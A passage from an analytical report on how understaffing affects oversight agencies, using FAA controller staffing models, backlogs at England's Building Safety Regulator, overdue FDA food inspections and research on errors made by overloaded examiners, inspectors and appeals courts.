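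In another respect, the 2023 study understates how many lawyers are needed. It assumes that a lawyer spends 2,080 hours a year on cases, which is 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, with no allowance for leave, training or administration. A lawyer in the invented office, with 975 hours for cases, could take 28 low-level felonies a year, not 59. Anyone who uses a published caseload limit should check how many case hours a year it assumes.

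Legal minimums often specify a task without saying how long it takes. The National Academies examined the FAA's rules on training for certified controllers and found a standard in hours only for recurrent training, which requires two eight-hour sessions a year. The rule on refresher training lists topics instead. Minimums also leave out complaints, follow-up visits and any problem that legislators didn't foresee. They are most useful for calculating the number of staff below which an agency cannot comply with the law.

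Logs tend to give too few hours and panels too many, so it is sensible to run the formula with both and report the range. An office can narrow the range by having a few experienced people work through a random sample of cases without time pressure and recording how long they take. This takes a lot of staff time, but a handful of complex cases may be enough to show whether the logs are badly wrong.

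### When the work cannot wait

The formula underestimates how many controllers are needed in air traffic control, because idle time at 3 a.m. cannot be used during the evening peak. Managers have to schedule enough controllers for the busiest periods every day, or reduce traffic.

An air traffic control position that must be staffed at all times, such as one radar screen, takes three eight-hour shifts a day. One of the FAA's planning models adds 30% for breaks, making 3.9 shifts. Controllers also have days off, leave and duties away from the screen, so a facility employs about 1.8 to 2.1 controllers for each one it needs on a given day. A single position therefore takes seven or eight people.

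The FAA's finance office sets a target for each of the agency's 313 facilities. It makes the calculation in three ways and uses the largest result, according to the National Academies:

- Peak traffic. Workload models estimate how many positions must be open in each quarter of an hour of the year, and a scheduling model converts these into shifts with the required breaks. The office finds how many controllers the facility needs on a day at the 90th percentile of traffic and multiplies by 1.82 to allow for days off, leave and other duties.
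- Average time on position. The office adds up the hours for which all positions are open in a year and divides by 1,040, so that the average controller directs traffic for at most five hours on each of 208 shifts. A facility with 52,000 position hours would need 50 controllers.
- Minimum cover. Small facilities have an agreed minimum number of controllers per day, which the office also multiplies by 1.82.

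These targets added up to 12,242 controllers for 2024. The FAA's 2017 rule on average time accounts for about 500 of them and mostly benefits large facilities.

A working group of the FAA's air traffic managers and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, developed a rival model. In a survey, each facility's leaders mark the positions that need cover in every half hour of a typical busy day. The group checks the answers against past records, allows for breaks and multiplies the result by 2.14. Its total for 2024 was 14,633, 20% more than the FAA's own. The National Academies estimate that the practical difference is nearer 30%, because the FAA's target can be met partly with transferred controllers who are still requalifying, while the joint model counts only fully certified ones.

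### Why the two models disagreed

| | FAA model | Joint FAA–union model |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours per controller per year | 2,087 | 2,087 |
| Leave and other time not worked | 357 | 384 |
| Other duties, such as training and meetings | 128 | 336 |
| Hours left for traffic shifts | 1,602 | 1,367 |
| Multiplier (paid hours ÷ hours left × 7/5) | 1.82 | 2.14 |
| National target, 2024 | 12,242 | 14,633 |
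| Target ÷ multiplier | 6,727 | 6,838 |

The models include a factor of 7/5 because facilities operate seven days a week and controllers work five. The last row shows the approximate number of controllers who must be at work on a busy day, which differs by less than 2% between the models. This comparison is rough because the FAA's rule on average time doesn't use the multiplier. But it suggests that the two sides disagree mainly about how much time controllers need away from traffic, rather than how much traffic a controller can handle. Other duties account for almost 90% of the difference in available hours.

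The FAA took its figure from timesheets, which show an average of 200 hours a year on these duties. It assumed that 72 of the 200 fit into quiet periods, leaving 128 to plan for. NATCA calls the timesheets flawed, and the National Academies largely agree. Some of the time spent on these duties ends up in a default category meant for controllers who are neither directing traffic nor doing anything else. The timesheets also understate the time needed for duties that controllers skipped or rushed, including training at some facilities.

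The working group instead added up the hours required by training standards, agency orders and the union contract, using timesheets only where it found no requirement. It arrived at 336 hours and assumed that none of this work could be done in quiet periods. The National Academies considered the total too high and could not verify much of it. The total includes 95 hours a year for teaching trainees, a figure based on the number of trainees in fiscal 2022. Updating this figure during a hiring surge would raise the permanent target, even though the extra teaching is temporary.

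The National Academies concluded that the true number of hours is unknown, but that 200 is probably too low and 336 probably too high. If controllers need 200 hours and none of those hours fit into quiet periods, the multiplier rises from 1.82 to 1.91. Even that modest increase, applied at every facility, would add nearly 600 controllers to the FAA's target.

The number of quiet periods also varies between facilities, so a single multiplier cannot suit them all. The control tower in Miami and the Anchorage centre, which handles aircraft en route, have similar targets of 98 and 92 controllers. But Miami handles 1.59 million operations a year and Anchorage about 600,000, so Miami's controllers probably have much less spare time for training.

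### What the 2025 review recommended

The National Academies recommended that the FAA keep its own model as the baseline, mainly because it can forecast future needs. For unusual facilities, they recommended adjusting the results with a structured survey like the working group's. They also wanted the agency to review its workload models, which date from 2008, 2009 and 2015. They could not establish whether either staffing model gives the right number, because that would require comparing close calls and other safety data at facilities above, near and below their staffing targets.

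According to the National Academies, the choice of model was not the main cause of the shortage. From fiscal 2013 to 2023, the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers it needed under its own model. Controllers were also unevenly distributed, with about 30% of facilities more than 10% below their staffing targets and another 30% more than 10% above. Since 2016, an average of 218 controllers a year have transferred out of the overstaffed facilities, but only 45 of them went to understaffed ones.

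NATCA (2025) rejected the review on the day it appeared, calling the FAA's model "the root cause of the staffing crisis" and saying that the agency was about 3,800 controllers short. The union is right that the model has weaknesses, and some of them are old. In 1988, GAO's *FAA Staffing* found that the agency's standards understated its needs because they did not adequately reflect peak traffic, complexity, attrition and training.

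But the model can't be the main reason for a shortage if the FAA did not hire the number of controllers the model produced. The union's own figures support the National Academies on this point. NATCA's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing* (2024) shows that the FAA cut its hiring target from 1,431 to 907 after the 2018–19 shutdown, and from 910 to 500 during the pandemic. A higher staffing target would not have prevented either cut, though it might have made the resulting shortage more visible. The FAA could still need more controllers than its model estimates.

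### How much of a controller a trainee is

An office must decide how to count partly trained staff before comparing its headcount with a target. The FAA's usual method counts a newly transferred controller as fully productive and a new trainee as zero, and both counts are wrong. The National Academies propose weighting each person by the hours they spend directing traffic on their own.

At the Austin tower in fiscal 2024, fully certified controllers averaged 1,111 hours each. The newest arrivals averaged 206, so each counts as 0.19 of a fully certified controller, and those at the three stages in between count as 0.49 to 0.65. Austin had the equivalent of 42 full-time people, 33 of them fully certified, which gives a weighted total of 36.8. An inspectorate could weight its trainees in the same way, using the number of cases each completes alone. The weights don't include the time that trainees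 take from their instructors, which has to be subtracted separately.

### How early to recruit

Organisations usually need to recruit many more people than they have vacancies. In a simplified example from the National Academies, a facility has 207 controllers, three more than its target of 204. It expects 17 to leave, which would put it 14 below target. It needs six more recruits to allow for training failures, so it has to hire 20.

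When training takes several years, the office has to look ahead to the date when the recruits will qualify:

recruits = (staff needed on that date − current staff who will still be there − trainees who will have qualified by then) ÷ share of recruits who qualify

The office that needs 17 people has 11 and no trainees yet. We assume that its load grows by 5% a year, 9% of its trained staff leave each year, recruiting and training take three years, and 60% of recruits qualify.

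| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies today | 17 − 11 | 6 |
| Current staff still there in three years | 11 × 0.91³ | 8.3 |
| Staff needed in three years | 16.9 × 1.05³ | 19.6 |
| Shortfall in three years | 19.6 − 8.3 | 11.3 |
| Recruits needed now | 11.3 ÷ 0.60 | 19 |

The office has six vacancies and needs 19 recruits. It may be unable to train them all at once. If each recruit took up 100 hours a year of trained colleagues' time, the office would lose 1,900 of its 10,725 case hours, or 18%, when it already cannot finish its work. It could spread the recruits over several years, which would prolong the shortage, or bring in retired staff as instructors. The FAA relies on former controllers to teach at its academy, and the National Academies identify a shortage of these instructors as the main limit on how many people it can train.

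An office should ideally start recruiting before it has any vacancies. Suppose the same office had all 17 posts filled and waited for the first resignation before recruiting. By the time the first recruits qualified, its staff would have fallen to fewer than 13, while the number needed would have risen to almost 20. Utilisation would reach about 1.3. To stay fully staffed, the office would have to recruit four or five people every year, even when every post was filled, and have earlier recruits already in training.

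Longer training makes the problem much worse. At the FAA's en route centres, which control aircraft between airports, new controllers take an average of at least 4.8 years to go from a provisional job offer to full certification. At the current loss rate of 9% a year, over a third of today's controllers will have left by the time someone offered a job now is certified. The largest airport facilities mostly take controllers who first qualified somewhere smaller, and that route takes about 5.5 years.

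The share of recruits who qualify is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. It fell from 81% for controllers hired in fiscal 2010 to 61% for those hired in 2019. Failure rates at the academy have ranged from 7% to 41% and tend to rise with the size of the intake, perhaps because the FAA has to accept weaker candidates. An office that plans a hiring surge should assume a lower success rate than it had with small intakes. If 50% of recruits qualified instead of 60%, the example office would need 23 recruits.

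These losses explain much of the decline in controller numbers. Between fiscal 2010 and 2024, the FAA hired about 1,200 people a year, of whom roughly 400 failed training. An average of 893 controllers a year retired, resigned or moved to other jobs, so departures exceeded successful recruits by nearly 100 a year. If 61% of recruits had succeeded, as in the 2019 intake, the agency would have needed almost 1,500 recruits a year to replace the controllers who left.

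The FAA is now hiring well above that level. Bedford, the head of the agency, told the Senate in *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident* that over 2,000 people entered the academy in 2025 and 2,200 would enter in 2026. But the benefit will be slow to appear. According to an earlier edition of the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan*, the agency hired 1,811 people in fiscal 2024 and the total workforce grew by 411, but the number of certified and transferring controllers rose by only 108. At the current pace of training, a recruit who receives an offer from an en route centre in October 2026 would on average become fully certified in the second half of 2031.

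## Estimating backlogs and missed checks

Recruits can take years to qualify, so an understaffed office will stay that way for a while. Its manager should be able to estimate how long cases will wait and how many faults inspectors will miss in the meantime.

### How waits lengthen near full capacity

The simplest queueing model has a single overseer who handles one case at a time. Cases arrive at random, and handling times vary widely around their average (they follow an exponential distribution). The average time from arrival to completion is then:

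mean time to completion = mean handling time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

A case therefore takes 5 times its handling time at 80% utilisation, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. If a case needs two days of work, the applicant gets a result after 10, 20 or 40 days on average. An eighth more cases raises utilisation from 80% to 90% and doubles the average time to a result.

A queue forms even though the overseer has idle hours, because the overseer can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. The queue also clears slowly. At 95% utilisation, an overseer whose cases take two days each shortens the queue by only one case every 40 days, so a burst of five extra cases takes about 200 days to clear.

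The model assumes that load and staffing stay constant, applicants never give up and the overseer never hurries. It also assumes a particular spread of handling times. Waits would be half as long if every case took the same time, and longer if a few cases were enormous. For the mix of 20-hour and 100-hour cases in the last section's example, waits are about 11% shorter than the formula predicts, so the formula gives a reasonable first estimate.

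Most offices have several overseers, and sharing a queue shortens the wait because a case waits only when all of them are busy. The table shows the average time to completion as a multiple of the handling time, calculated with the Erlang C formula, the standard extension of the model to several staff.

| Utilisation | One person | Five people sharing a queue | Ten people sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
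| 80% | 5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Pooling works only if staff are interchangeable. Ten specialists who cannot take each other's cases have ten separate queues, and the first column applies to each. Pooling also doesn't help for long if people leave, because when an office of ten at 90% utilisation loses one person, the other nine are at 100%.

Above full utilisation the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing, but the backlog is easier to calculate. An office that receives 110 cases a month and completes 100 has 120 extra cases after a year. By Little's law, the approximate wait is the number of open cases divided by the number completed per month, so the extra cases add 1.2 months. The office must complete 110 cases a month to stop the growth, and 120 a month to clear the extra cases within another year.

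### England's Building Safety Regulator

Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. It oversees residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Construction, cladding repairs and many refurbishments cannot start until the regulator approves the design at a checkpoint called gateway 2. Completed work needs another approval at gateway 3. The statutory deadline for a gateway 2 decision is 12 weeks.

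In July 2025 the average wait was 36 weeks, according to Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions*. That December, a House of Lords committee called the delays "unacceptable" after repeated complaints of waits over nine months (Tuahene, 2025, *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*). Some of those waiting lived in buildings with dangerous cladding, so the delays prolonged their risk.

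Other figures for the summer of 2025 range from a median of 25 weeks for all decisions, in Inside Housing's *BSR approves more than 11,000 new homes but misses forecasts*, to a median of 43 weeks for approvals of new buildings alone, in Sims's (2026) *“Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%” reports Building Safety Regulator*. The difference in coverage probably explains much of the gap. A year later, the regulator was taking 22 weeks to approve a new building but only six to reject one, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications*. An average that includes rejections therefore makes approval look faster than it is.

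Chris Griffin-McTiernan, the regulator's deputy director of operations, explained the causes in the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). The original plan relied on hundreds of untested assumptions. By early 2024 there were many more applications than expected, and each took many more hours. These errors multiply, so if both numbers are 30% higher than planned, the load is 69% higher, and an office designed for 80% utilisation is at 135%. Two other building control providers also closed, and about 50 projects, some with buildings already finished, passed to the regulator without any of their records.

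The regulator had also made pooling difficult. Each application went to a team from several organisations, usually including the local authority and the fire service. Assembling a team took six weeks, half the statutory period, before any assessment was done. This kind of coordination is slow even when nobody is badly overloaded. If each of four organisations has someone free in 80% of weeks, all four have someone free in the same week only 41% of the time.

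The regulator decided in the summer of 2024 to hire many more people. Recruitment took six months, and another three passed before the new staff's cases reached a decision. Output rose from about 50 decisions a month to 209 in August 2025.

#### Poor applications or too few staff

It is hard to say how much of the delay was the applicants' fault. Tim Galloway, a deputy director of the regulator, discussed the quality of applications with Apps in *‘Assure yourself, and you will have a much easier time assuring us’*. Only 31% of applications were approved, 44% were invalid because they lacked required information, and 25% were withdrawn or rejected. The applicant's own analysis of one rejected design showed the smoke control system pushing smoke into evacuation routes.

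The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) estimates that well-prepared applications progress about 50% faster than poorly prepared ones. Even if that means they take half the time, a well-prepared application would have taken at least 18 weeks when the average was 36. Poor preparation therefore cannot explain the whole delay. But the estimate understates the effect of poor preparation, because poorly prepared applications also take up staff time that other applications need, which delays them too.

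An office can directly measure how long it and the applicant each hold a case by recording the date whenever the case passes between them. A shortage of staff can still make each of the office's turns longer.

#### The reforms and their results

A new leadership team took over in summer 2025, and in August the regulator opened an Innovation Unit with its own inspectors and engineers for new buildings. This is an example of pooling, and the regulator says it cut the time to assemble a team from months to days. The regulator also began sending batches of other applications to outside experts and appointed account managers to deal with applicants. In January 2026 it left the Health and Safety Executive to become a separate body, and in April it started a plan to speed up cladding repairs and other remediation.

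The regulator took longer to clear the old cases than it had forecast. In October 2025 it had 91 older new-build applications and expected to decide 77 by the end of November, but it decided 29. The cases left in an old backlog tend to be the hard ones, so an office's average output is a poor guide to how fast it will clear them. By late February 2026 only three remained, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator cuts Gateway 2 legacy backlog to three cases* (2026). The regulator had also moved 18 to a new category for complex cases, so anyone judging the result needs to know whether it counted those as cleared.

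In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, the regulator made 403 gateway 2 decisions and approved 92% of the applications it decided. The table leaves out 21 decisions on hospitals and other health service buildings.

| Type of work | Decisions in 12 weeks | Median time | Live cases | Weeks to decide all live cases at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 42 | 20 weeks | 183 | 52 |
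| Remediation | 122 | 32 weeks | 292 | 29 |
| Internal refurbishment | 218 | 30 weeks | 1,116 | 61 |

For remediation, the last column is close to the actual wait, as expected when a queue is fairly steady. For refurbishments, it is twice the actual wait, probably because many applications leave the queue without a decision. FIS (2026), a trade body for the interiors industry, reports that the regulator decided 166 refurbishment applications from May to July, while 257 were invalid or withdrawn. Approval rates exclude invalid and withdrawn applications. Including them for all types of work lowers the approval rate for that period from 82% to 44%, which is more comparable with the earlier 31%.

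For new buildings, the gap between 20 and 52 weeks is more worrying. Developers rushed to apply before a new levy took effect on 1 October, and monthly applications rose from 17 in July to 34 in August and 64 in September, then fell to 6. The model's assumption of random arrivals does not hold here, because independent arrivals averaging 30 a month would almost never produce a month of 64. Even if invalid applications leave the queue at the summer rate of one for every three decisions, clearing the 183 live cases would take 39 weeks. A developer who applied in September may well wait longer than 20 weeks unless the regulator speeds up or rejects many of the rushed applications.

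Median times also exclude cases that are still waiting, which makes any new unit look faster than it is. The Innovation Unit's first approvals, in December 2025, took around three months, but the unit had existed for only four months. By February its median was 18 weeks. For the same reason, the regulator's figure of 22 to 26 weeks for remediation applications submitted in 2026 will probably rise as slower cases finish.

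The regulator can foresee its next peak in workload, because developers are building 24,689 homes that have passed gateway 2, and each building will need approval at gateway 3 before anyone moves in. None of these projects had reached final assessment by November, so the regulator still has time to estimate how many hours the assessments will take.

### When inspections come less often

A shortage of inspectors lengthens the interval between visits. Suppose a fault becomes visible some time before it causes harm, and an inspection during that time detects it with a certain probability. If the warning is shorter than the interval:

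chance of catching the fault in time = (length of warning ÷ interval between visits) × probability of detection

If faults give six months' warning and a visit has a 0.8 probability of detecting a fault during that time, yearly visits catch 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of faults in time, and visits every two years catch 20%.

| Interval between visits | Chance of catching a fault that gives six months' warning |
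|---|---|
| 3 months | 96% |
| 6 months | 80% |
| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 20% |
| 3 years | 13% |
| 5 years | 8% |

If a fault gives six months' warning, inspectors who visit quarterly have two chances to find it, so moving to half-yearly visits lowers the probability of finding it by only 16 percentage points. Beyond six months, doubling the interval halves that probability. An agency should therefore find out how much warning its faults usually give before it lengthens an interval.

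Some faults, such as poor hygiene in a kitchen, persist without causing an immediate accident. The average time before an inspector finds one is the interval between inspections × (1 ÷ probability of detection − ½), or three-quarters of the interval if the probability is 0.8. Both formulas assume that faults start at random times, that a second inspector is no more likely to miss a fault because the first one missed it, and that nobody else notices the problem. They also leave out deterrence, which could make infrequent visits more useful than the formulas suggest.

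When utilisation is above 1, a manager can estimate the new interval between inspections by multiplying the required interval by utilisation. If every missed visit must still be made, the backlog at the hypothetical inspectorate, which has 360 repair stations and capacity for 300 visits a year, grows by 60 visits each year. In practice, an inspector who arrives late does one inspection rather than two, and the next interval starts from that visit. The interval then settles at 14.4 months instead of 12, and the chance of catching the fault falls from 40% to 33%.

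### FDA food inspections

The Food and Drug Administration oversees nearly 80% of the US food supply. A 2011 law requires it to inspect high-risk domestic food facilities at least every three years and the rest at least every five. According to GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, published in January 2025, the agency missed these targets every year from fiscal 2018 to 2023, the latest year with complete data.

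It missed only 7% of the high-risk facilities due in fiscal 2019. After that year's government shutdown and the start of the pandemic, the share rose to 40% in 2020 and 49% in 2021. The share for other facilities reached nearly 74%. Overdue facilities joined the next year's list, which made each new target harder to meet.

*FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025), by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department (HHS OIG), found that the FDA inspected 12,595 facilities in 2017 but only 10,151 in 2023. Normal inspections had resumed two years earlier, so the pandemic does not explain the whole decline. Meanwhile, the number of facilities requiring inspection grew by more than 5,000. The report's figures are enough to estimate the interval between inspections. The last two rows of the table use the invented detection probability of 0.8.

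| | High-risk facilities | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facilities | 22,000 | 53,000 |
| Required interval | 3 years | 5 years |
| Inspections needed per year | 7,333 | 10,600 |
| Average inspections per year | 4,326 | 5,913 |
| Utilisation | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Interval at this pace | 5.1 years | 9.0 years |
| Average time to find a persistent fault (at required interval) | 3.8 years (2.3) | 6.7 years (3.8) |
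| Chance of catching a fault with six months' warning (at required interval) | 8% (13%) | 4% (8%) |

At a steady 5.1-year interval, about 41% of high-risk facilities would be overdue at any time. HHS OIG found a lower share, 26%, among facilities that operated continuously from 2021 to 2023. New and temporarily closed facilities may account for the difference. Even inspections on the legal schedule would catch few faults that give only six months' warning, so routine inspections are better suited to finding long-standing problems than sudden contamination.

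Problems can persist through repeated inspections. FDA investigators found *Listeria*, a dangerous bacterium, at a Florida facility in four consecutive inspections. The FDA made a follow-up visit within six months, which HHS OIG considers timely, for only 9% of significant violations.

Some of the inspections in the FDA's totals were visits to closed premises. Investigators arrive unannounced, and they could not complete nearly a third of the domestic inspections that the agency counted towards its targets. Such a visit is useful if it removes a defunct business from the list, but between 2017 and 2023 investigators also went to 8,732 facilities that were seasonal or temporarily closed. HHS OIG found that 88% of these were not actually inspected in the rest of that period. By contrast, the FDA does not count remote assessments towards its targets.

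#### Too few investigators

FDA officials told GAO that limited workforce capacity was the main obstacle. In July 2024 the agency had 432 food investigators, 90% of its authorised number, and nearly a quarter were eligible to retire. It was not hiring fast enough to outpace its losses, and a new investigator takes about two years to train. By mid-2025, close to 20% of the posts were vacant, according to officials quoted in CBS News' *FDA food inspector vacancies near 20% after Trump hiring freeze*. A department spokesperson told CBS that the FDA was inspecting all facilities on time. A month earlier, however, the agency had reported nearly 90 vacancies and increasingly constrained capacity in its response to the inspector general.

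Money is another constraint. The FDA's average cost is $28,600 for a high-risk inspection and $14,900 for any other. At those rates, the roughly 7,700 missing inspections would cost about $156 million a year, as much as the agency spent on all domestic food inspections in 2023. This estimate is probably too high, because the same rates overstate what the agency spent on the inspections it did make. Scaling up its actual spending in proportion gives about $115 million.

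GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* (2026) shows that staff for human drugs grew by 152% between fiscal 2008 and 2024, while staff for food and cosmetics grew by 54%. The growing workload in drug regulation accounts for some of the difference, but drug companies' fees and their sensitivity to delays probably contribute too. Congress funds almost all of the food and cosmetics staff, whereas drug companies pay fees for reviews and the FDA commits to deadlines in return. A drug company also loses sales while it waits for approval, but a food company has little reason to complain about a late inspection.

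#### A target nobody expects to meet

The shortfall is far larger abroad. The FDA interprets the 2011 law as requiring 19,200 foreign food inspections a year, but it averaged 917 a year from fiscal 2018 to 2023 and planned 1,008 for fiscal 2024. Officials call the target unrealistic. In a 2023 analysis that it did not send to Congress, the agency concluded that 4,695 inspections a year would be best, but it also said it could not afford that many.

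Twenty investigators specialise in foreign work and do about 35% of foreign inspections, roughly 18 each under the 2024 plan. At that rate, 4,695 inspections would take about 265 specialists, equal to well over half of the FDA's food investigators. A calculation like this would at least let Congress choose between paying for more staff and accepting a lower target. FDA officials could not say whether 20 was the right number of foreign investigators, and GAO recommended that the agency work out how many it needs.

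GAO's *Food Safety* (January 2026) found that the FDA had completed 41 of 46 requirements in the 2011 law but had no process for assessing whether its rules prevent illness. Without such a process, the agency can count its overdue inspections but has little basis for estimating how many illnesses the longer intervals between inspections cause.

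## Recognising the errors that overload produces

The estimates of missed faults in the last section were based on an inspector having a 0.8 probability of detecting a fault during a visit, however busy the office is. Overload can lower that probability, so an office may complete every visit on its list and still find fewer problems. Overload usually leads to more *misses*, which are real problems that overseers had in front of them but did not detect. Misses attract less attention than *false alarms*, which are harmless items flagged as problems, because companies complain when they are wrongly accused but have no undetected fault to complain about.

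Hiring more overseers reduces some of these errors but hardly affects others. An overseer who skims files because there are too many will probably do better with fewer, but a baggage screener who misses a weapon in an X-ray image because so few bags contain one may miss it even when the workload is light.

### Less time for each case

An overseer with too little time looks at less of the evidence and tends to make the decision that takes less work to justify. For US patent examiners, that decision is approval, because the law presumes that an application is valid. An examiner who cannot set out a reason to reject it has to grant the patent.

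In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman measured the effect using a US Patent Office rule that cuts an examiner's time per application with each promotion. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, a junior examiner (grade GS-7) gets 45.1 hours per application and a senior examiner (GS-14) gets 23.4. They followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.16 million applications and compared each examiner's decisions at different grades. Supervisors generally assign applications within a technical field at random, so senior examiners are unlikely to grant more simply because they receive better applications.

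| Measure | Average in the data | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +10 to +19 points |
| Share of rejections that are for obviousness | 45% | −5 points |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner found | 55% | −2 to −5 points |
| Patents that Europe and Japan also allowed | 44% | −7 points |

The ranges depend on how the analysis separates promotion from years of experience. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents, and examiners made relatively fewer of these rejections as their time shrank. The last row matters most. The European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application and apply similar standards, allowed fewer of the patents that senior examiners had granted. The extra patents were therefore probably worse than average, rather than a sign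 that senior examiners are better at recognising good inventions.

Examiners' grant rates rose even after promotions that left formal supervision unchanged, which counts against the rival explanation that they grant more because they are supervised less. Only the last two promotions give examiners the authority to sign off their own work. Within the higher grades, an examiner's grant rate jumped after promotion and eventually drifted down again, which looks more like adapting to a tighter limit than enjoying more freedom.

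Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner, the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. The office's time allowances stayed almost the same from 1976 until 2010, when it added two hours per application. Meanwhile, the stock of earlier inventions to search kept growing, so an allowance that was once adequate could become too short.

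The mechanism should carry over to safety oversight, but the direction of the error may not. An inspector who records a violation has to collect evidence and defend the finding, so inspectors in a hurry will probably record fewer. At England's Building Safety Regulator, by contrast, the builder has to demonstrate that the design is safe, and a rejection takes much less time than an approval. Some of that difference arises because bad applications are easy to reject, but hurried staff might also wrongly reject sound designs. Managers can tell which errors to look for by finding out which decision is quicker to write up.

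### Later visits in the day

Fatigue and the wish to go home can also make inspectors less thorough, even when their average workload looks reasonable. Ibanez and Toffel analysed thousands of food-safety inspections in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. Inspectors cited fewer violations the more of the day they had already spent inspecting, and fewer still when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection and 5.1% fewer when a visit was likely to run late.

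These effects are small on average. *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* reports 12,017 inspections, of which 5,328 were the inspector's first that day and only 1,100 were the fourth or later. Each later position in the day reduces the violations cited by 3.2%, so we estimate that inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations than if every visit had been the first of the day. Around a fifth of visits were at risk of overrunning by more than half an hour, which adds another 1% to the loss. But a fourth visit yields almost 10% fewer violations than a first, which disadvantages anyone who depends on that visit.

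Inspectors were also stricter after a bad inspection, citing more violations at a restaurant if the one they had visited just before had many, or had got worse since its own last inspection. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if this effect doubled and the effects of the schedule disappeared. The schedule seems to account for well under half of that 11%, so the figure is not an estimate of the effect of fatigue.

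The supplement also converts the 11% into a 44% fall in US hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which is hard to believe. The conversion relies on a study of Los Angeles restaurants, where a 5% improvement in compliance scores accompanied a 20% fall in admissions. The supplement applies that ratio to all foodborne illness in the country, including illness from food prepared at home, although it acknowledges the uncertainty.

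A manager could easily miss the fatigue effect in an office's own records. In the raw data, the correlation between violations and the time already spent inspecting that day is only 0.01, and the effect appears after the analysis adjusts for other differences between visits. This may be partly because inspectors are stricter in the afternoon after a bad morning. An office could make a fairer comparison by scheduling visits in random order for a few months.

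More staff would shorten the days, but a better schedule might be enough. The inspectors averaged 1.7 inspections a day but made four or more on 18% of days. Spreading visits evenly would remove most of the late ones, if travel and other duties allow it. I expect the same pattern in other inspections that depend on the inspector's persistence, though it should be weaker where a checklist requires a measurement for every item.

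### Deferring to whoever decided first

Many overseers review decisions that other people have already made, and they are tempted to accept those decisions when overloaded. Huang (2011, *Lightened Scrutiny*) tested this in US federal appeals courts, which review trial court rulings.

After the attacks of September 2001, the Justice Department rushed to clear a backlog of about 56,000 deportation cases. Many of the people who lost appealed to the courts. Two regional appeals courts received about three-quarters of these cases: the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which covers the western states. Their caseloads rose by more than 40%, while those of the other appeals courts rose much less.

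Huang looked at how the courts decided unrelated civil appeals, such as copyright and employment disputes, rather than the immigration cases, whose quality had probably changed along with their number. Before the surge, the Second Circuit overturned at least part of the trial court's ruling in about 10% of these civil appeals and the Ninth Circuit in about 13%. Three years into the surge, both rates were about four percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, a relative fall of roughly 40% in the Second Circuit and 30% in the Ninth. The rates at the other courts stayed flat.

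An earlier staff shortage makes the result more convincing. By spring 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 judgeships were vacant, so each remaining judge had about 1.6 times the normal load, before counting any help from senior or visiting judges. Reversals fell sharply, then rebounded when the Senate filled four of the seats later that year. A change in the judges' politics can't explain both the fall and the rebound. Most of the judges who left were Republican appointees and all the new ones were Democratic appointees, so the court moved in the same political direction both times.

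The extra deference may not be a mistake. Huang suggests that a court without time to study a case may do better to trust the trial judge, who had more time with it. But upholding a ruling also takes less work than writing a researched opinion overturning it. Either way, some people lost appeals they would have won in a quieter year, even though the official standard of review did not change. Litigants apparently did not notice, since they kept filing appeals at the usual rate.

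This should apply to any overseer who signs off someone else's work, such as an FAA employee reviewing the findings of an outside designee. It also means the errors may appear in work other than the work that caused the overload. After a serious incident at one airline, an agency should check whether its reviews of other airlines have become more lenient. The rebound in the Second Circuit is good evidence that adding staff can fix the problem, at least when the new staff are already qualified.

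A falling rate of overturned decisions is by itself weak evidence of overload, because the original decisions may have improved. An office can check whether they have by asking a second reviewer to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision.

### A hurried first sorting

An office that cannot examine every case has to sort them by risk, and a dangerous case rated too low may never get another look. This can happen when a probation officer rates a dangerous person as medium risk.

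Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases, of which 50 are dangerous, and fully inspects the 200 that look riskiest. A full inspection has an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous case.

| | Careful sorting | Hurried sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases sent for full inspection | 45 | 35 |
| Dangers found | 36 | 28 |
| Dangerous cases in the low-risk pile | 5 | 15 |

Even with perfect inspectors, the office with hurried sorting would find 35 dangers, one fewer than the office with careful sorting and imperfect inspectors. Adding staff therefore helps most if some of them work on the sorting. But offices often give this work to whoever is junior or free, because each decision takes only a few minutes.

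The mistake also tends to persist, because sites that nobody visits produce no findings and so look safe. A risk model that learns from past findings will keep ranking them lowest. The FAA's virtual inspections could distort its risk models in a similar way.

An office can check the sorting by fully inspecting a random sample of the low-risk pile, but the sample has to be large. In the example with hurried sorting, 15 of the 800 low-risk cases are dangerous, so inspecting 40 gives only a 45% chance of finding any of them, and finding none is weak evidence that the sorting is sound. Raising the chance to 90% would take about 150 inspections.

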